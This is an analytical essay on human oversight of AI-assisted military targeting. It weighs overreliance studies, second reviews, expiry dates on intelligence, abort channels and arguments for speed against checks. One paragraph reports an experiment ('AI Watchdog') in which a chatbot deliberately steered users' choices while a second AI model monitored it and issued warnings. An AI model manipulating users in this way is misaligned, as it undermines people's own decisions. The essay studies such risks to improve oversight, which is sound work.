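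The forcing designs also seem to have made people less accurate when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups (57 and 56 percent), which implies that accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from roughly 72 to 67 percent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that the forcing designs reduced reliance on correct advice. If the same percentages applied to 1,000 target files, 100 of them wrong, staff would accept 16 fewer bad targets but misjudge about 45 more good ones. That could be a good trade for buildings, which a force can check again the next day, but a poor one for missile launchers, which may have moved by then.

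Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) and tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

A newer experiment more clearly separates the effect of waiting from the effect of thinking. Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, had 398 people write an essay about the four-day working week. In one group, a chatbot would not write text for participants until their draft contained a position and an argument for it. In another group, the same function unlocked after the same delay as for someone in the first group. Sixty people in the timed group gained access before they finished. At that point, only 22 of them had written a position and an argument for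 it, and 16 had not written anything.

Total time on the tasks did not differ significantly between the groups. People who had to produce an argument spent longer on the essay and reported more effort than people with an ordinary chatbot, but were quicker at judging AI-written passages afterwards. But they were not clearly better than the timed group at noticing which passages contained errors. Su and colleagues also recruited the timed group separately, and 14 of its members did not get their scheduled access because of a software fault. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a required task changes how people spend their time than that it helps them catch mistakes.

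*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, is less encouraging, describing the overall record of attempts to improve people's reliance on AI as mixed. A simpler option is to warn people beforehand. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found, in experiments set in a medical context, that such warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people adopted. A targeting cell could give such a warning at the start of each shift, though these experiments don't show whether it would still work after someone had reviewed dozens of files.

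### Recording a view before seeing the machine's

A targeting cell could show an analyst an image without the software's yellow box, label or confidence score, and ask what each building is used for. The software's answer would appear only after the analyst had written their own. If the two answers differed, someone else would have to look at the file.

Evidence from other fields suggests that the timing of AI advice affects how much it influences people. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested delayed AI recommendations in urgent medical decisions. In 31 of 102 cases with a wrong recommendation, participants had answered and moved on before it appeared, and in only two did they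 switch to a wrong answer after seeing it. But people who finish before the advice arrives will also miss advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

People may also defend a bad first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 participants had disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 percent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. An analyst who is sure that a building is a headquarters could therefore dismiss a correct warning that it's a school.

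If the analyst and the software make the same mistake, recording the analyst's view first could even increase confidence in it. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. If the analyst and the software both rely on the same old image, their agreement is weak evidence of what the building is now. Still, the recorded answers would let a force measure how often its analysts and its software were each wrong, which it cannot do from the final decision alone.

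Someone has to build this option into the software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the Pentagon's rules for buying software, using an AI targeting program as a test case. It found extensive general guidance on responsible AI, but no fixed checkpoint where a program manager must show, before moving on from planning, that the design allows meaningful human oversight.

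### Stating the evidence against a target

The analyst who proposes a target usually knows its file best, so it makes sense to require that person to state what might be wrong with it. The wording of the requirement matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third to do both, while a fourth had no such task.

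People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but their advantage was statistically significant only over the "what if" group, not over people with no forcing. The paper's adjusted analysis reports that they gave less accurate feedback, but it also reverses which tasks were hard, so this may be a coding mistake. Doing both exercises brought no clear benefit. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so asking officers which form they prefer would be a poor way to choose one.

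For the fuel depot, the assumptions might be that it supplies only the brigade and that its offices are empty at night. An analyst can check both, whereas a box labelled "evidence against" is easy to fill with "none known", especially late in a shift. On a better form, the analyst would enter the date of the newest image, what people in it are doing, and which source outside the target database they searched. The analyst could still lie or skim, but would leave a record that a reviewer can test.

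### Expiry dates on intelligence

A warning that intelligence is old still leaves the decision to use it to a commander who may be in a hurry, as commanders reportedly were before the Minab strike. If the intelligence entry has an expiry date, it can't be used after that date until someone updates it.

The age limit for information about a target should depend on the kind of target. A lorry's location may be out of date within minutes, a bridge's position can stay valid for decades, and a building's use falls somewhere in between. If 1 percent of the buildings on a list of 1,000 change use each year and nobody checks the list for eight years, about 77 entries will be wrong. If staff recheck every entry every two years, the average entry is a year old and only about ten are wrong at any time. At half an hour per check, this takes 250 hours a year, or roughly six or seven weeks for one analyst.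 These numbers are illustrative, but the work is small compared with a day of review during a campaign, and staff can do it in peacetime.

An expiry date fails if staff renew entries without checking them. Renewal should require a new image and a statement of what the building is used for, and the database should record who made it. Commanders will need a way to override the limit, for instance if an enemy headquarters is directing an attack and its entry is a month out of date. If the override takes one click, they will probably use it for the whole list on the first day of a war. Requiring a senior officer to approve each override separately, with a reason, would add the most delay when many entries have expired.

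Even a fresh entry can be wrong, because an analyst may have misread yesterday's image.

### What a second reviewer adds

When staffs built target files by hand, several people handled each target before it reached the commander. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* warns, in its observations on a report by Arthur Holland Michel, that software can merge their work into one output that a person can only approve or reject. A second reviewer restores some of the lost scrutiny.

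Suppose analysts nominate 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A first review catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and leaves 40. An equally good second review, done independently, catches 60 percent of those and leaves 16. In general:

*wrong targets left = wrong nominations × share missed by the first review × share of those also missed by the second*

A second reviewer who uses the same faulty database may miss nearly everything that the first one missed. All the figures in this table are illustrative:

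| Second review | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Separate sources, catching 60 percent | 16 |
| Same database, which caused 30 of the 40 missed errors | 34 |
| Same database, which caused all 40 | About 40 |
| Separate sources, but both reviewers relax and catch only 40 percent | 36 |

The last row shows a different danger, which is that each reviewer may work less carefully because they expect the other to find the mistakes. If each catches less than about 37 percent of the wrong targets, two reviews miss more of them than one careful review would.

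Reviewers aren't independent if they see the same software output before judging a case. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would find the system credible. When later suggestions were wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half of the time. If two of them erred independently, both would be wrong in about 30 percent of those cases. The true figure would probably be higher, since the same suggestion pulls both towards the same wrong answer.

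A second reviewer should begin without seeing the software's label or the first reviewer's verdict. The ICRC wants users to be able to cross-check an output against another source. For a building, this could be a more recent image, a business listing or someone who knows the town. Confirmation from a second agency doesn't help if that agency copied its coordinates from the first one's database.

Independent review takes a lot of time. Suppose that each review also wrongly rejects 5 percent of the good targets. After the first review, 895 files remain. At half an hour per file, a second reviewer needs about 448 hours to read them all and finds 24 errors, or one every 19 hours. The second review also removes another 43 good targets from the list. But if half of the remaining errors are in the 200 files with the oldest or thinnest intelligence, a second review of only those files finds 12 errors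 in 100 hours, or one about every eight hours, the same rate as in the first review.

This is a good reason to give a second review only to the riskiest files, provided the force can identify them. The force should also send a small random sample to second reviewers, because otherwise it would never learn about errors in files that looked safe.

### Approval from higher up

The US and Israeli militaries require higher approval for a strike when the number of civilians it is expected to harm passes a threshold. A senior commander may know more about the campaign, have more lawyers and feel less pressure to hit one particular target. But if a school is listed as a naval building, the estimate of civilian harm may be too low for the strike to be referred.

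A force could include the chance of a mistaken identification in the estimate. Suppose a file predicts two civilian deaths if the building is a headquarters, but there is a 5 percent chance that it's a school, where 150 people would die. The average expected harm is then:

*0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 150 = 9.4 deaths*

If the limit were five, the local commander would make the decision under the first estimate but would have to refer it to a superior under the second. The 5 percent figure has to come from the force's record of past errors, because staff who are sure of a target will otherwise enter zero.

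The level of doubt could also trigger the referral directly. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, proposes a "second pair of eyes" for AI-recommended strikes above a set threshold. The trigger could be the estimated harm or the fact that the recommendation came from an ally. Each unit would decide who the second authority is and how much delay the review may add. The proposal addresses a real problem, because an officer who receives an ally's recommendation may know neither the analysts nor the software behind it.

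Senior commanders also have limited time. If the rule refers 50 of 1,000 targets to one general and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 12.5 hours. If it refers 200, they take 50 hours, and the general will probably start approving targets based on summaries. Subordinates can also avoid referral by splitting one attack into several smaller ones, so the rule has to count related strikes together.

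### Advisers who can hold a strike

The American procedure already includes a military lawyer's advice, but the commander decides. A power to hold would go further by stopping the attack until someone answered the adviser's question or a more senior officer overruled the adviser. The adviser would not need a permanent veto. If only an officer outside the targeting cell could lift the hold, and had to record why, a commander in a hurry couldn't ignore the adviser, but the hold also wouldn't delay an urgent attack for long if the adviser was overcautious.

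The adviser still needs enough time to identify a concern. In a hypothetical case in an article on The Cove, an officer has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and a lawyer has 30 seconds to advise. The article proposes a script of five questions, which would leave six seconds for each. One is whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". Another is "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" These are good questions, but a lawyer who has not already seen the evidence can hardly answer the first in six seconds. The script would probably help more if the lawyer used it while analysts were still building the file.

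The same article proposes flagging recommendations based on suspect data. A flag would not stop the strike, but would lead to more documentation and a review afterward. These could prevent later mistakes, but would not protect the people at the flagged target.

An adviser may hesitate to put a strike on hold if the commander writes the adviser's performance report. The force could reduce this pressure by having advisers report to a separate chain of command. It should also count how often each adviser puts a strike on hold, because an adviser who never does so in 1,000 targets may be receiving excellent files or may not be reading them.

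### The US civilian-harm programme

In 2022 the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, began a programme to reduce civilian harm, with a 36-step action plan. Late that year Congress wrote the programme's main office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law with bipartisan support. The centre's job was to develop and spread ways to prevent, reduce and respond to civilian harm. According to Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*, the centre had a full-time director and an initial core staff of 30 civilians in April 2023, and the Pentagon expected it to grow. One branch assessed harm to civilians, and staff also discussed updating the no-strike list.

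Much of this work happens long before an attack or after it. It supports the other devices, because a harm threshold depends on realistic estimates and a reviewer needs an accurate list of protected places. None of the press accounts describes the centre's staff as having the power to hold a strike.

The reported cuts to the centre and to Central Command's civilian-casualty team came under Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth. In March 2026 the Daily Beast, citing a Politico report, said the centre had previously had a workforce of 200. That number is hard to reconcile with a core staff of 30 in 2023, though the office may have grown or Politico may have counted people elsewhere in the programme.

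Hegseth could not close the centre completely because Congress had approved it, but by March 2026 it had only a small fraction of its staff. Wes Bryant, who had led the harm-assessment branch, told the Associated Press that the remaining staff had no budget. More than 45 senators raised the cuts in a letter to Hegseth that month. Restoring the staff would bring back expertise, but giving them the power to put a strike on hold would need a separate decision.

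### Stopping a strike after approval

The legal duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after approval, but people can fulfil that duty only if a warning reaches someone who can act on it. An abort channel needs a person who keeps watching the target, has a direct line to the crew or launcher, and has the authority to order a stop without first finding the commander.

Suppose an analyst sees children enter a building two minutes before impact. If the warning must pass through four desks and each takes 45 seconds, it arrives a minute too late. With a direct line it might arrive in ten seconds. The choice of weapon also matters, because a pilot who hasn't yet released a bomb can turn away, but nobody can call back an artillery shell. Planners who expect civilians to move around a target therefore have a reason to choose a weapon they can still divert, or to approve the strike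 only shortly before launch.

Stopping a strike through the channel should require less evidence than approving it did. If the analyst must prove that the figures are children, the bomb will probably fall first. A false alarm will delay the strike or lose the target, but the force can approve the attack again if the target is still there. Either outcome can be dangerous when the target is about to attack, so the person on the line also has to know how urgent the strike is.

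Maven reportedly detected a farmer in a field and issued a warning before the people watching had noticed him, which shows that software can help identify reasons to abort a strike. But an abort channel doesn't help with errors that nobody can see from above. For example, a crew that believes a school is a barracks may mistake the people running from it for soldiers.

### Software that looks for reasons to reject a target

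Software could also search for evidence against striking each target. Palantir reportedly added such a function to Maven after the Minab strike. Zhou and Greipl, an ICRC legal adviser and a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argued in 2024 that AI tools built specifically to protect civilians were largely missing. They suggested software that recognises protective emblems and maps how parts of a town's infrastructure depend on one another. If five teams each planned to strike a different one of a town's five pumping stations, such a tool could warn them that together they would destroy them all.

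*AI Watchdog* (2026) gives some idea of how people respond to such warnings. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices. For some of them, a second AI model monitored the chatbot and issued warnings. People followed the chatbot's steering 71.7 percent of the time without warnings and 53.7 percent of the time with them. When participants also had to write a reply to each warning, the researchers detected no benefit over having no warnings, although the groups of 30 were too small to rule out a modest one.

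People who received the plain warnings did not report being more aware of manipulation. They may have deferred to the monitor much as others deferred to the chatbot. *AI Watchdog* describes the monitor as a second layer of persuasion and calls for it to be independently audited. The monitor's classifier matched the script 92 percent of the time on the test used to select it, but only about 80 percent of the time during the experiment.

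Whether such software adds a real check depends on its data and on what reviewers do when it raises no objection. Suppose it catches half of the 100 wrong targets, and reviewers independently catch 60 percent of the rest. Then 20 get through instead of 40. But if reviewers relax because they expect the software to catch errors, and they catch only 20 percent of the rest, 40 get through, as many as without the software. Some staff reportedly did expect Maven to flag stale intelligence at Minab. Reviewers should therefore give a target the same scrutiny whether or not the software objects to it.

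False alarms are the other difficulty. If the software also objects to 20 percent of the 900 good targets, it produces 180 false alarms and 50 correct ones, so fewer than one objection in four is right. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models, mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites an experiment with coloured highlights in which readers skimmed when there was too little interruption and felt burdened when there was too much. A language model told to argue against a target will also nearly always produce an objection. Each objection should therefore point to a record that a person can open, such as a dated image or a school's listing.

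How software presents its output may also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. When a biased AI recommended a response, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. By analogy, software could report that a new image shows a football pitch instead of recommending that the reviewer reject the target. The reviewer would still have to judge what the pitch means, and a description might also influence the reviewer less when the software is right.

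An enemy that knows how the software works could create false evidence, for example by publishing a website for a school that doesn't exist. If an objection removed the target automatically, a few fake listings could protect a headquarters. If an objection only puts the target on hold until a person has checked another source, the deception delays the attack, and a real school has a better chance of coming off the list.

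## The case for speed and the replies to it

Most of these checks take time, which US policy aims to save. In the memorandum of 9 January that set out this policy, Hegseth told commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He did not define alignment, but the word usually means how closely an AI system does what people want.

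The memorandum is mostly about how quickly the Pentagon adopts AI, not how quickly an officer approves a strike. Hegseth wants new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. But he also ordered monthly reports on "operational cycle-time" for seven leading projects, including one that runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A team that shortens its reviews will report a better cycle time even if those reviews were catching mistakes.

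Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the plan measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability. This is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", but the published text does not mention harm to civilians. The 30-day target is also a problem, because a model may be replaced before staff have had time to learn where it goes wrong.

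In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved a new, unpublished edition of its joint targeting doctrine. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays Bloomberg's report that existing rules are based on a person starting each action, while the new edition describes AI starting some steps under human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. Much depends on which steps the software may start. Requesting a new satellite image harms nobody, but if software could move a target towards approval by itself, a busy staff would have to act to stop it. Under the existing rules, the target does not advance until somebody acts.

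The arguments for speed are better than the memorandum's slogans, and they are most convincing when an enemy weapon is already on its way.

### Incoming missiles

In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. American destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more, but this time the Gravely had to use its automated close-range gun, one of its last defences. If the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour, it would have taken 48 seconds to reach the ship from eight miles away and six seconds from one mile.

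Ballistic missiles leave even less time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now leads Central Command, says in an interview transcribed by Rev, *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, that the Houthis' anti-ship ballistic missiles travel at about 3,000 miles an hour. At that speed, a missile would travel more than four miles during a five-second pause. CBS News reports that destroyer crews often have only seconds to decide whether to fire and which weapon to use.

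Several kinds of weapon exist for this situation. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) covers short-range air defences such as the Phalanx gun, long-range ones such as Patriot, and systems that stop rockets fired at vehicles. Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, can also engage incoming threats automatically if the crew allows it.

Few supporters of deliberate friction want a crew to wait in these cases, and the five-second proposal excludes incoming munitions. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that Phalanx and the similar Goalkeeper have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than later autonomous weapons. A missile has nobody inside it, and shooting one down by mistake usually wastes only the interceptor, which can cost as much as $4 million.

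American policy already treats these defences separately. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior review of most autonomous weapons. It exempts those that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against urgent or overwhelmingly numerous attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they select only "materiel targets". But "materiel" is broader than "projectile" and arguably covers a crewed aircraft. The exemption may also change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to rewrite the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

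Even in ship defense, much of the thinking happens before an attack. The Houthis attacked US warships 170 times in 15 months, or about once every three days. Cooper told a conference covered by Defense One (2025) that before one of those attacks, sailors on the USS Stockdale used threat analysis from a naval base to adjust their radar and tactics at least three times in six to nine hours. The crew therefore had hours to decide how the ship would respond, even if they had only seconds to fire. A force can use that time to ask which airliners cross the area and what the system would mistake for a missile.

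### Targets that can leave

The argument for acting within minutes is serious. A missile launcher on a lorry can fire and drive away before a staff finishes an ordinary review. If it fires at a town, waiting has led to civilian deaths too, and a commander who waited for a more complete file shares some responsibility for letting it go.

A force that needs to strike faster may be able to save time on steps other than the review. Suppose a launcher stays in place for 12 minutes after a drone spots it. Handing its location to a missile unit takes four minutes, reviewing and approving the target takes three, and the missile flies for six, so the strike arrives a minute late. Abolishing the review would make the strike arrive two minutes before the launcher leaves, but so would cutting the handover to one minute. The 18th Airborne Corps's best-known gain in speed was also in the handover.

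Software may also be least reliable on the targets that most need a quick response, because their crews hide them. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives against targets in the open. A force could reasonably let software speed up attacks on launchers in a desert and still want a person to look closely at a covered object in a village.

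### Lives lost through delay

Waiting directly endangers soldiers under fire. There seems to be no public count of soldiers or civilians who died because a check delayed a strike, so nobody can compare that number with deaths from mistaken strikes. Armed forces could collect the figures by recording each target they lose during a review and what it did next. Without such a record, a commander will remember a launcher that escaped during a review but may never learn that a building rejected as a target was a school.

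Hurrying can also injure the people it is supposed to protect. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader describes a decision he made in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

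Waiting might not have saved them, since every source agreed. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have. This supports the claim that faster analysis can protect people, as it did when an algorithm spotted the farmer before the human observers did. But the benefit comes from warning someone who can still stop, and a force can speed up warnings without speeding up approvals.

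Ramos opposes letting machines make the final decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer things to mistake for a target. That is broadly right for missiles, but aircraft can be harder to identify. The crew of the USS Vincennes destroyed an airliner over the sea, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

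### Which decisions are urgent

It helps to separate these cases by how soon the force must decide and whether it can later reverse a decision to wait. Nobody can undo a killing, but a commander who holds fire on a building today can usually strike it tomorrow. If a ship's captain waits to fire on an incoming missile, there may be no later chance to shoot it down.

| Target | Time to decide | Chance to strike later | Cost of a mistaken attack |
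|---|---|---|---|
| Missile heading for a ship | Seconds | None | Usually an interceptor |
| Unidentified aircraft | Seconds to minutes | Shrinks as it approaches | Everyone on board |
| Missile launcher on a lorry | Minutes | Poor once it moves | The people in and near a civilian lorry |
| Suspected fighter on a list | Often hours or days | Fair, if the force can find the person again | A civilian, and perhaps a family |
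| Headquarters building | Usually days or longer | Very good | Everyone inside |

The times in the table are approximate, and there are exceptions, such as a building that a general is visiting for only an hour. But the best examples of decisions that cannot wait involve projectiles. They are little help in deciding whether staffs should approve hundreds of buildings a day, or names on a list, as targets at a similar pace. The difficult cases are in the middle of the table, where a force has minutes to decide and a mistake kills people.

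### An opponent that does not pause

Even a commander with time to check a target may worry that the enemy will skip its own checks. Watson describes Chinese writing on "intelligentized" warfare, which focuses more on using AI in command and planning than on autonomous weapons. According to the American studies she summarises, Chinese military analysts want to combine data and automate parts of command so that their forces can act before an opponent has organised a response. Ross Coffman, a retired US lieutenant general, makes a stronger claim. He told Schogol, of the news site Task & Purpose, that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. His example was a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically.

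Some researchers conclude that close human control slows militaries too much. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that acting at AI's speed brings more advantage than keeping to the slower pace at which countries agree on norms. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, write that direct human control cancels out the speed that makes AI useful. They propose that a commander instead state the purpose and limits of a mission and let the machine act within them, much as a good officer delegates to subordinates.

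Human approval cancels the advantage of speed only when it is the main cause of delay. A cruise missile flying at 550 miles an hour takes about 55 minutes to reach a building 500 miles away. If review took one minute instead of ten, the missile would hit about 56 minutes after the request instead of 65. Those nine minutes rarely matter against a building, but they would decide a fight between two drones.

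Delegating to a machine also differs from delegating to an officer. In their own comparison of military principles, Hepworth and colleagues list mutual trust as inapplicable to machines and shared understanding as only partly applicable. Annett would keep a person directly in control of "commitment-sensitive decisions" for legal clarity and control over escalation. She doesn't list these decisions, but a strike on an occupied building could well be one.

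The Ukrainian developers face a capable enemy every day and are under great pressure to move quickly, but they still see a use for a human decision. Matviyuk said that an operator always commands the final strike, to protect civilians, and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times gave a similar answer. However, these companies are describing their own products, and Matviyuk also wants drones to need their operators less and less. Judging by his figure for camouflaged targets, the limits of the software seem to be part of the reason for keeping the operator, so developers may drop the practice as the software improves.

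Jamming is a better reason for autonomy than speed. If the enemy cuts the link to a drone, no operator can approve its attack, however much time there is. War on the Rocks, an American defence site, argues that forces in the Indo-Pacific may have to fight without reliable communications, and that people should exercise judgement before they deploy the weapon. This is reasonable for a drone sent after warships in open sea, but much less so over a town, where civilians may arrive after launch. The Pentagon's directive partly addresses this problem. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended must end it or get further human input, so without a link it must end the engagement.

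### When restraint depends on the other side

How much a force should respond to an enemy's speed depends on what each side gains by hurrying. In this table, two opposing forces each choose between careful review and fast approval. Each pair of invented numbers gives the result for force A, then for force B, and higher is better.

| Force A | Force B | If speed always pays | If both do best with careful review |
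|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Fast | Careful | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Careful | Fast | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Fast | Fast | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If speed is always an advantage, A does better by being fast whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful opponent, and 2 instead of 1 against a fast one. B faces the same choice, so both hurry and get 2, when both could have got 3 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A alone then slows down, it loses a point and B gains two, so A has no military reason to do so unless the two sides can make an agreement that each can verify, or haste brings some other penalty.

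In the last column, both forces do best if both are careful, perhaps because they waste fewer missiles and are less likely to widen the war by accident. But a careful force still does badly against a fast one, so each needs some confidence in the other. If *p* is the probability that B will be careful, A's average results are:

*careful: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p*

*fast: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p*

Careful review is better for A when *p* is more than one half. One-sided restraint is then risky but can succeed, especially if B notices it and becomes more willing to slow down. But Watson cites the strategist Thomas Schelling's warning that if each side fears that waiting makes it more vulnerable, both may have reasons to strike first, even if neither is aggressive. Trust is also hard to build because the enemy can barely see a pause inside a headquarters. A government can publish a rule requiring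 two hours of review, but its opponent can't easily check whether anyone follows it.

Both versions assume that the enemy's speed changes the value of one's own checks, which is true in an artillery duel but hardly true when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for decades. The United States would have gained nothing by striking the Minab school without checks, however quickly Iran was approving its own attacks. For such targets, careful review can be the better choice whatever the enemy does, because a mistaken strike kills civilians and wastes a missile. One side can then restrain itself without having to trust the other. A force can also approve strikes on launchers quickly and strikes on buildings slowly in the same war, so it doesn't have to choose one row of the table for every target.

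The law applies even when haste brings an advantage. Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. The ICRC's study of customary law concludes that the duty to respect humanitarian law does not depend on reciprocity. This matters for states that are not party to the treaty.

The enemy's conduct can still reduce the time available to check a target. If its guns move after five minutes instead of twenty, a ten-minute check may no longer be feasible, and a commander can cite that as a reason for haste. The enemy's indifference to civilians is not such a reason, because its failure to check its own targets doesn't reduce the time the other side has to check theirs.

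### When a pause becomes a click

Another objection is that people soon stop using a pause for anything. In September 2026 Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time.

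Mysyshyn was questioning whether human control is real, but supporters of speed can use the same point. If staff click through every pause, the force loses time, nobody is safer, and the government can still say that a human decided. Officials rely on that assurance. Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions", according to CNN. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a post in which Cooper promised that humans will always make the final decisions about what to shoot. Neither statement specifies what the human has looked at. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, praised Maven for letting a commander identify a target and choose how to attack it by clicking on a screen.

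The usual reply is that this criticism applies only to bad pauses, since a pause can require a form with facts that someone else can check instead of just the press of a button. The reply is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism if good pauses tend to turn into bad ones as a campaign goes on.

A force can't tell from the approval rate whether the pause has become a formality, but it can find out by planting errors. Suppose it adds 50 files that it knows to be wrong to those awaiting review. If the reviewers reject 40 of them, the pause is working. If they reject two, the pause is a formality and the force should redesign or abolish it. Supporters of friction should accept abolition in that case, because the hours spent on the pause could go to a check that works. But the force can't reasonably abolish the pause and assume that the errors have gone too.

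Annett suggests building legal and policy limits into the software and command procedures instead of adding periodic outside reviews. This could make some checks harder to click through. For instance, a database that blocks expired entries works even if the operator is too tired to notice them. But designers can build in only the limits they have thought of. RUSI also warns that even with tight guardrails, technology may drive human decisions when people and machines work at different speeds.

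### Whether faster targeting wins wars

The case for speed assumes that acting faster brings victory closer. There is good evidence for this in defence. Four American warships, including the USS Mason, had shot down more than a dozen Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles by the time CBS News visited the fleet, and they could not have done so at the pace of an ordinary target review.

Most of the public evidence on attacks concerns how much a force did. In the Iran campaign, US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). RUSI finds no earlier American campaign in modern times with precision strikes at this rate, and says AI seems to have made it possible. These figures do not show how many of the targets mattered, or what Iran would have done if the same strikes had taken twice as long.

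Comparisons with the 2003 invasion of Iraq complicate the claim that speed wins wars. The invasion brought down the Iraqi government within weeks, but American troops then fought in the country for years. Mysyshyn said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, yet the war was still going on in March 2026, four years after Russia's full-scale invasion. Faster targeting may have kept Ukraine from losing, or the two sides' gains may have partly cancelled out, but the length of the war alone is not enough to tell.

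The same gap appears in the wider argument about an AI race. In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one side argued that an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later, and the other replied that speed and innovation do not produce security by themselves. The debate concerned national policy rather than targeting, but the reply also applies to a daily count of strikes, which measures speed and does not show whether the strikes improved security.

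No public study seems to have tested whether faster targeting improves the outcome of a war. A useful one would compare similar operations at different speeds and count enemy attacks prevented, soldiers lost and civilians killed. It would also have to separate time saved in finding targets and passing on data from time saved by checking less. Central Command could start with its own records from Iran and compare launchers it struck within minutes of finding them with launchers it struck after an hour, counting how many missiles each group fired between being found and being struck.

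## Delay in the decision to go to war

A fast targeting cell can help a state fight a war, but political leaders must first decide whether to start one. Delaying that decision can do more than correct a single strike, because the state may avoid the war altogether if the delay exposes a false warning. But if the warning is true, the delay gives the enemy a head start.

### When a state may use force first

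Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, Article 51 allows a state to use force only after it has been attacked. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, finds the law unsettled. The United States, Britain, Australia and Israel, among others, claim a right to strike first against an imminent attack, while several states reject this right.

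Hardly any state accepts preventive self-defence, which means attacking a threat that may never materialise. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq nuclear reactor, arguing that it had to act before the reactor went "hot". The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

Self-defence must also be necessary, so a state may not use force if peaceful means alone would reasonably stop the attack. Lawyers trace this rule to the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed near Niagara Falls in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave "no choice of means and no moment for deliberation".

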